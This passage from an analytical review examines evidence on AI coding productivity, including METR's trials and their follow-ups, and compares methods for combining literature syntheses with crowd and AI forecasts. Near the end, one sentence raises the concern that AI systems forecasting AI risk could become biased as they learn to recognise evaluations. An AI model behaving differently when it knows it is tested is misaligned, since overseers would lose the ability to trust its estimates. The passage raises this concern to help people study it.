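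Published studies would have misled a reviewer in the same direction. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments that found speed-ups of 56% and 21% on set tasks, and field studies in which output rose by 14% to 51%. In the 56% study, participants wrote a very basic web server, a common exercise that probably appeared many times in AI models' training data.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and had unwritten conventions that AI missed. AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the developers were overoptimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it when it didn't help. Most of these reasons wouldn't apply to somebody starting a small new project, and Becker and colleagues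 warn against generalising the result to other settings or later models.

### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI coding agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust the result.

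| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The 10 who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results rules out a small slowdown. The change between the first two rows is better supported, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two estimates were independent. However, the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16.

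The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose Nadia has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 30% of her time. If she holds back three of the four, the seven tasks she submits show a saving of only 11%. The random assignment still works for those seven tasks, but they no longer represent her work.

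METR (2026) considers its new figures a likely lower bound on the true speed-up and only very weak evidence of its size. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

At least one review of AI-assisted programming, *Vibe Coding* (2026), misreports the follow-up. It states that the estimate for the original developers stayed "essentially unchanged", but the estimate went from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's wording may have caused the error. It described the new result as "a speedup of -18%", which looks like an 18% slowdown if the minus sign is taken literally.

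METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anybody to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes METR's pilot, in which everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The design removes the main reason for dropping out, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next. Estimating the total speed-up would take a chain of such comparisons going back to work without AI, and errors would build up at each step.

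### What the reviews found

Two teams reviewed the literature in 2026 and disagreed about whether its results could be pooled. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity. (This Maier is not the one who reanalysed the nudge studies.) AI improved productivity by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

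The effects varied very widely (I² = 99%). The figures imply a prediction interval from about −0.7 to 1.4, or from a serious slowdown to a huge gain. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two weren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

Participants ranged from beginners learning to program to the experienced developers in METR's trial. Nine studies measured time, four counted commits (sets of changes saved to a project), and one counted lines of code. An average in standard deviations also can't be converted into a speedup such as 1.5 times, the kind of number timeline models require.

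Maier and colleagues name the underlying AI model for 11 of the 16 estimates, and nine of those used GPT-3.5 or an older model. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication, found that the average stayed stable, and suggested that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The stable average is weak evidence for this, because the later papers often tested the same early tools.

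The meta-analysis team registered their plan and finished their search in December 2025 and published in May 2026, whereas a medical review typically takes about two years. Even so, the meta-analysis includes METR's finding of a 19% slowdown but not the follow-up, which came out in February 2026.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, judged that pooling the studies' results wasn't feasible. They found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Even "time to complete a task" could mean a direct measurement, a rating on a scale or a percentage the developer guessed. Positive results were more common when studies relied on developers' impressions than when they used objective measures or statistical tests. This fits METR's trial, in which developers' beliefs differed from the measured results. An earlier review,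 *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), had catalogued the methods, benefits and risks reported in 37 studies.

A single large study that applies one method to several generations of tools avoids some of these problems. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that suggest code as people type raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. These results are evidence that better tools make a substantial difference, although adopters weren't chosen at random and may have been about to become more active anyway.

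But the number of software releases rose by only 30%. People still have to check the code and put products together, and that work hasn't sped up as much. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same kind of bottleneck at 718 companies, where reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision after firms adopted agents.

### Which error cost more by late 2026

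The forecasters were wrong about early 2025, and anyone still relying on the trial's result in late 2026 was probably wrong about the speed-up at that time. Comparing the two errors requires an estimate of the current speed-up, but there seems to be no public randomised comparison of programmers with and without 2026 models.

The best substitute is a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026. In it, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their estimates of the increase in their work's value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The survey is a weak source because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the trial showed that such answers can be far too high.

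The trial also allows a rough correction of estimated speed-ups. Its developers thought a task that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken 80 minutes with it, when it had taken 119. An estimated threefold speed-up would cut the same task to 33 minutes. Adding the 39-minute error gives 72 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Multiplying by 119/80 instead gives 50 minutes, a speed-up of 2 times.

If the true time is below 90 minutes, the economists' forecast of 61 is closer to it than the trial's 119. Both corrected figures are well below 90. METR's figures for late 2025, 82 and 96 minutes, are on either side of 90, and they probably understate the speed-up. So by 2026 the economists' forecast, which had been badly wrong, was probably closer to the truth than the trial's careful measurement from the previous year. This doesn't show that the forecasters were skilful, because they were asked about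 early 2025.

The outdated measurement was probably the more harmful error for judging how fast AI research is accelerating. The AI Futures Project's timeline model requires the gain above normal speed to keep doubling, so if it started from a slowdown, which is a negative gain, it would never reach automation. The trial also gave people a reason to dismiss newer evidence. On wunan's page on an online forum, one commenter rejected an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that Claude Opus 4.5 made them two to three times as fast, citing the trial's finding that people overestimate such effects. That finding is a reasonable argument for discounting the estimate, but not for assuming that the true effect is small. One comment is weak evidence of harm, though, and no decision with documented harm seems to have depended on the 19% figure.

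Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the gain in research output from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, the gain in a researcher's output is 8^0.5, or 2.8 times, under a standard economic formula. The gain in research progress is smaller, perhaps 1.8 times, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa then used the old trial to check whether the code count exaggerated the gain. Developers in that trial had written perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for that lowers the gain in a researcher's output to about 2 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

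METR's later study of Anthropic found progress running at about twice its earlier pace, which is broadly consistent with this but hard to check. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

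For a company that sells software, overestimating AI's effect may still cost more than underestimating it. Commits nearly tripled but releases rose by less than a third, so a manager who planned for three times as many products based on commits would be far off.

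## Ways to combine a synthesis with a crowd forecast

In late 2025, a software manager could have found conflicting figures for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, with METR's trial implying 119 minutes with AI and the economists' forecast implying 61. The simplest way to use both is to average them, which gives 90 minutes. METR's own estimates for late 2025 were 82 and 96 minutes, so averaging would have worked well, though partly by luck.

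### When an average helps

The formula for AGI forecasts with correlated errors becomes simpler when there are only two estimates, such as a synthesis and a crowd forecast. If each has a standard error of s and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + r) / 2

If a synthesis and a crowd forecast are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them halves the variance and reduces the typical error by 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 5%.

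The formula assumes that both estimates are unbiased, but the nudge estimates were both too high. The published literature gave 3.2 percentage points after correction for publication bias and the median forecaster gave 4, while the government trials averaged 1.4. Averaging the two estimates gives 3.6, which is further from the trial result than the literature's 3.2. When both estimates are too high, their average can't be more accurate than the better one. The average is closer to the truth than either estimate only if the truth lies between them and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. The manager's 90 minutes met those conditions because the trial was out of date and the economists had been too optimistic.

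A weighted average of a synthesis and a crowd forecast isn't always more precise than the better of the two alone. If the synthesis has a standard error of 1, the crowd has a standard error of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is lowest with all the weight on the synthesis. At a lower correlation, giving the crowd some weight lowers the variance, but the correlation is usually unknown.

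Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 288 sources in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* and found that neither people nor quantitative methods were better in general, which is a reason to combine them. They also cite the view that shared information is one of the biggest obstacles to combining people's judgments. One remedy they describe is to make forecasters compete. Competitors have an incentive to exaggerate what only they know, which makes each forecast less honest but can make the average more accurate because their errors are less correlated.

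### Crowds and models in the pandemic

During COVID-19, researchers could directly test combinations of human forecasts and statistical models, because official figures came out within weeks of each forecast. The models used a stated procedure to turn existing evidence into an estimate, as literature syntheses do, though they weren't syntheses themselves.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected people's forecasts of weekly cases and deaths from October 2020 to March 2021 and compared them with the median forecast of other research teams' models. The table shows errors for forecasts two weeks ahead, on a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges, so lower scores are better.

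| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams' models | 1 | 1 |
| Crowd alone | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Other teams' models, the crowd and one further model | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The mixture was within about 1% of the best option on each measure. It did not beat the crowd on cases or the models on deaths, but it was a safer choice for anyone who didn't know beforehand which would do better.

People adapted fastest when German cases peaked in November, perhaps because they knew the government had announced a partial lockdown. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and models handle that relationship better than intuition. The crowd had a median of only six people per forecast, and the only two who took part every week were study authors.

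An inaccurate forecast can still improve a combined one. One of the study's own models was 22% worse than the other teams' combined forecast of deaths, yet adding it would have improved that forecast at every range from one to four weeks. Bosse and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a model differs from the others in the right direction but goes too far. A median limits how far such a model can shift the combined forecast. When they used a mean instead, adding the model mostly made the forecast slightly worse.

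McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in the United States, reported in *Chimeric forecasting*. They combined 46 models with forecasts from 391 members of two forecasting websites, in six monthly rounds from January to June 2021. As in Germany and Poland, adding people's forecasts improved the predictions of cases but did not clearly improve those of deaths.

This support is weak because there were only six forecasts of each kind and the epidemic was shrinking throughout. Forecasters skipped 71% of the forecasts they could have made, and the results depended on how the team filled in the missing ones. Weighting forecasters and models by their past accuracy did not consistently improve on equal weights. The value of such weights is also disputed for expert panels.

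A mixture doesn't need many members. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, found that a combined forecast needs more than three models to be reliably accurate, and that further models improve it less and less.

### Updating a forecast as data arrive

When a trial's results come out after a forecast, averaging the two does not account for how much data the trial collected. A better method is to treat the forecast as a small imaginary trial and pool it with the data from the real participants.

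Before the laboratory trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks. Suppose that forecast is worth ten participants, of whom 2.7 succeeded. Hong and colleagues then observed 4 successes among 77 real participants, so the updated estimate is

(2.7 + 4) / (10 + 77) = 7.7%

If we give the forecast the same weight as fifty trial participants, it adds 13.5 imaginary successes to the trial's 4 successes among 77 participants. The combined estimate is 17.5 / 127, or 13.8%, compared with 5.2% from the trial alone.

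The more imaginary participants a forecast counts as, the less uncertain it is. A forecast of 27% counted as ten participants has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and one counted as fifty has about 6. An analyst should base the number on the forecasters' past errors and fix it before the results arrive, because otherwise they could easily choose whichever number gives a welcome answer.

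The data can also show that the forecast was given too much weight. If it had deserved the weight of fifty participants, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes would have been about 1 in 1,700. With a weight of ten participants, the chance would have been about 4%. Since the result would have been so unlikely at fifty, it makes more sense to conclude that the forecast was overconfident than to report the combined estimate of 13.8%.

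The forecasters revised their estimates too. Their median for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was 7%, which is what the formula gives if the original forecast is given the weight of about seven participants. But they were predicting results for newer models, and if they expected those models to help more, they must have given their old forecast even less weight.

Even a forecast given the weight of only ten participants can change whether AI appears to help. In the trial, 5 of 76 people without AI succeeded (6.6%). Forecasters expected 12%, and combining the two gives 7.2%. The success rate with AI divided by the rate without it was 0.79 in the trial and becomes 1.07 after updating. The trial had only nine successes, so a small amount of prior opinion is enough to move this ratio above or below 1.

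A result about last year's models should also lose weight over time. Suppose a trial in 2027 finds 20 successes among 77 participants. If the analyst counts the earlier evidence in full, as 87 participants, the new estimate is 16%. If the analyst cuts that evidence to the equivalent of ten participants, the estimate is 24%. The lower weight seems more sensible for a quantity that depends on the AI model, although there is no standard rule for choosing the weight.

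### Three lines of evidence on the climate

In 2020, a team of 25 scientists led by Steven Sherwood and Mark Webb applied the same logic to a much larger literature to estimate climate sensitivity, roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Expert reports had mostly put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C since 1979.

The team assessed three lines of evidence: physical processes such as changes in clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and older climates such as the last ice age. For each line, they estimated how probable the evidence would be at every possible value of the sensitivity, then multiplied the three results. The product is negligible unless a value is reasonably compatible with all three lines. The formula was mechanical, but its inputs depended on the team's judgment, for instance about how uncertain the cloud response is.

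The resulting range of 2.6 to 3.9°C had a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. It stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when the team tested other assumptions, including that the lines of evidence shared errors.

This combination was more likely to work than averaging the nudge estimates. Ice-age temperatures and satellite measurements of clouds are separate sources of data, so a fault in one needn't affect the other, whereas many of the nudge forecasters had read the journals whose results they were judging. But the answer is still sensitive to the choice of data and method. Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, later changed some of the data and the statistical method and got a likely range of about 1.75 to 2.7°C.

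### Measuring one step and forecasting the next

An experiment can measure whether beginners succeed in a laboratory, but not whether their success would lead to an epidemic. To estimate that link, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, given each of several hypothetical results of a 2026 repeat of the trial.

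| Imagined success rate with AI | Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in beginners' success therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk probably rose much less than success because the definition also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, whom the trial didn't study.

The forecasters disagreed far more about the baseline risk than about the effect of the trial. In the first survey, the middle half of their baseline estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. So their answers are probably more useful as a multiplier than as absolute probabilities. For example, a ministry with its own estimate of outbreak risk could double it if a new trial found a fivefold gain.

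Once the real result was known, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Conditional forecasts like these are very hard to check. If nobody repeats the trial, or a repeat doesn't find 25% success, the 0.7% never applies. If a repeat does find it, 2028 will most likely still pass without such an outbreak, which would be almost equally likely under 0.3% and 0.7%. It would take about 750 outbreak-free years to get 20-to-1 evidence for 0.3% over 0.7%. Some of the extra risk might also come from other AI capabilities, since AI that helps beginners do well is probably better at many other things too.

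Organisers can at least check whether a person's answers are consistent. A person's overall risk estimate has to equal the average of their estimates under each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Someone who gives 0.3% if few beginners succeed and more if many do can't consistently give 0.2% overall, unless they expect success to be even rarer than in the lowest scenario. The survey's medians show that pattern, with 0.3% for the 5% scenario and 0.2% overall after the trial. But medians can be inconsistent even when every individual's answers are consistent, so organisers have to check each person's answers separately.

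Conditional forecasts can also show which measurements are worth making. In a pilot soon after GPT-5's release, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants assumed that AI was already beating human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. A test with month-long projects could therefore settle most of the disagreement. Both groups thought they would learn little from results on an existing set of day-long tasks, because many participants already expected AI to do well on it.

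No such measurement would settle the disagreement about consequences. The experts' median probability was more than 18% for each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year, while the superforecasters' was less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress would become ten times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to give reliable medians, but the difference between the two questions is striking.

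Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts considered how to combine experiments, incident records and expert estimates in one model. They conclude that there is no established method. They also point out that the number of pairs of inputs that could be correlated grows from 10 in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten, and that most current models treat inputs as uncorrelated.

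Their main suggestion is to keep several models with different assumptions and compare or average the results, as weather forecasters do. They argue that confidence should rise when the models agree, but this holds only if the models could have been wrong independently of each other. The two nudge estimates, for example, agreed closely, and both were far too high. It seems safer to rely on the workshop's more modest point that models may agree about which precaution helps most even when they disagree about total damage.

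### Showing forecasters the synthesis

Organisers can give forecasters the synthesis and let them decide how far to trust it, instead of combining two finished estimates with a formula. The forecasters can then allow for things the formula would leave out, such as a new policy or a fault in the studies.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, tried a version of this for 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. Participants saw a model's estimate of the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and could adjust it. A simulation then turned the adjusted number into forecasts of cases and deaths. These were about as accurate as people's direct forecasts of cases but less accurate than their direct forecasts of deaths. But participants could preview only the cases their number implied, and they couldn't change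 the model's assumption about what share of cases would die, so the poor result for deaths may be due to the software as much as to the method.

Forecasters who have read a synthesis no longer provide separate evidence, so averaging their answer with the synthesis counts the synthesis twice. Suppose an official would have guessed that a nudge adds 2 points, reads a synthesis with an estimate of 8.7, and settles halfway at 5.35. An analyst who then averages 5.35 with 8.7 gets 7.0, which gives the synthesis three quarters of the weight instead of the half the official intended. Recording forecasts both before and after people read the synthesis avoids this and shows how much they changed their minds.

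A synthesis can also help without a crowd if its interval is widened to match the method's past errors, and the same goes for a crowd's ranges. In a study of case forecasts for Germany and Poland, the crowd's 90% intervals contained only 55% of the actual case numbers two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, the two-week intervals would have to be 2.2 times as wide to hold 90%, and the four-week intervals 3.3 times as wide. The study suggests that such widening is promising, because the crowd's central estimates were good even though its ranges were too narrow.

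The same can be done for meta-analyses in psychology. The average of 36 models, the most accurate method on the 15 replicated effects, had a typical error of 0.16 standard deviations. That suggests a 95% interval of about 0.3 on either side of a new estimate, even if the published interval is narrower. Widening the interval doesn't remove bias. The uncorrected meta-analyses overestimated effects by a factor of 2.6 on average, so an analyst would need to lower the estimate first. Both steps assume that new cases will resemble past ones, and a few weeks of a pandemic or 15 psychology experiments are a small basis for judging estimates of AI risks.

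### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can do much of this work alone by reading the published studies, searching for recent news and returning a probability within minutes. Until recently, such forecasts were clearly worse than those of skilled people, but by mid-2026 the difference had almost disappeared on the questions used to test them.

ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters, takes some of its questions from data series such as share prices and the rest, its market questions, from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market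 questions, which tend to need more judgment. The system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and updated little, although they do better in teams. The institute corrects for the age of the forecasts statistically, but acknowledges that the correction becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also notes that an older model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it saw, so the system may have been copying the crowd. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection about copying matters a great deal for AI risk, since most of these quantities have no market price to copy.

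However, a comparison with newer human forecasts gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best people may be better than any one system.

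Adding more bots made the forecast worse. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, compared with 0.26 for a team of the best ten. As with human crowds, the choice of forecasters mattered more than their number.

These tests show that AI can process public information about the near future roughly as well as skilled people can. The 297 questions Metaculus scored in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months. Neither these results nor the superforecasters' record on short-term questions is direct evidence about a date in the 2040s or the probability of a catastrophe. An AI system that estimates a scaling exponent or the uplift from AI will read the same published studies as a human reviewer, so its agreement with the literature is weak confirmation.

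Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes three open problems after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute:

- **Conditional questions.** About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters.
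- **Causal questions.** To learn whether better AI causes more outbreaks, a forecaster has to separate its effect from everything that tends to accompany it. An AI system could forecast every combination of ten yes-or-no factors, which makes 1,024 cases and would exhaust a human panel. Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The institute is testing it in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.
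- **AI progress.** In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months. AI forecasters apparently shared the error that superforecasters had made in 2022.

The last problem limits the use of AI forecasters as an independent check on human ones. Jackson and colleagues also raise the concern that an AI system estimating AI risks is judging systems much like itself. As systems get better at recognizing evaluations, such estimates might become biased in ways that are hard to detect.

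Cheap AI forecasts would make it much easier to test the combinations described above. Researchers could take an AI system whose training data end before a large trial reported its result, ask it to predict that result with and without the earlier meta-analysis, and repeat this for hundreds of trials. They would have to check that the results hadn't leaked into the training data. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range instead of a single probability. Scores on those questions would show whether AI systems' ranges are less overconfident than people's.
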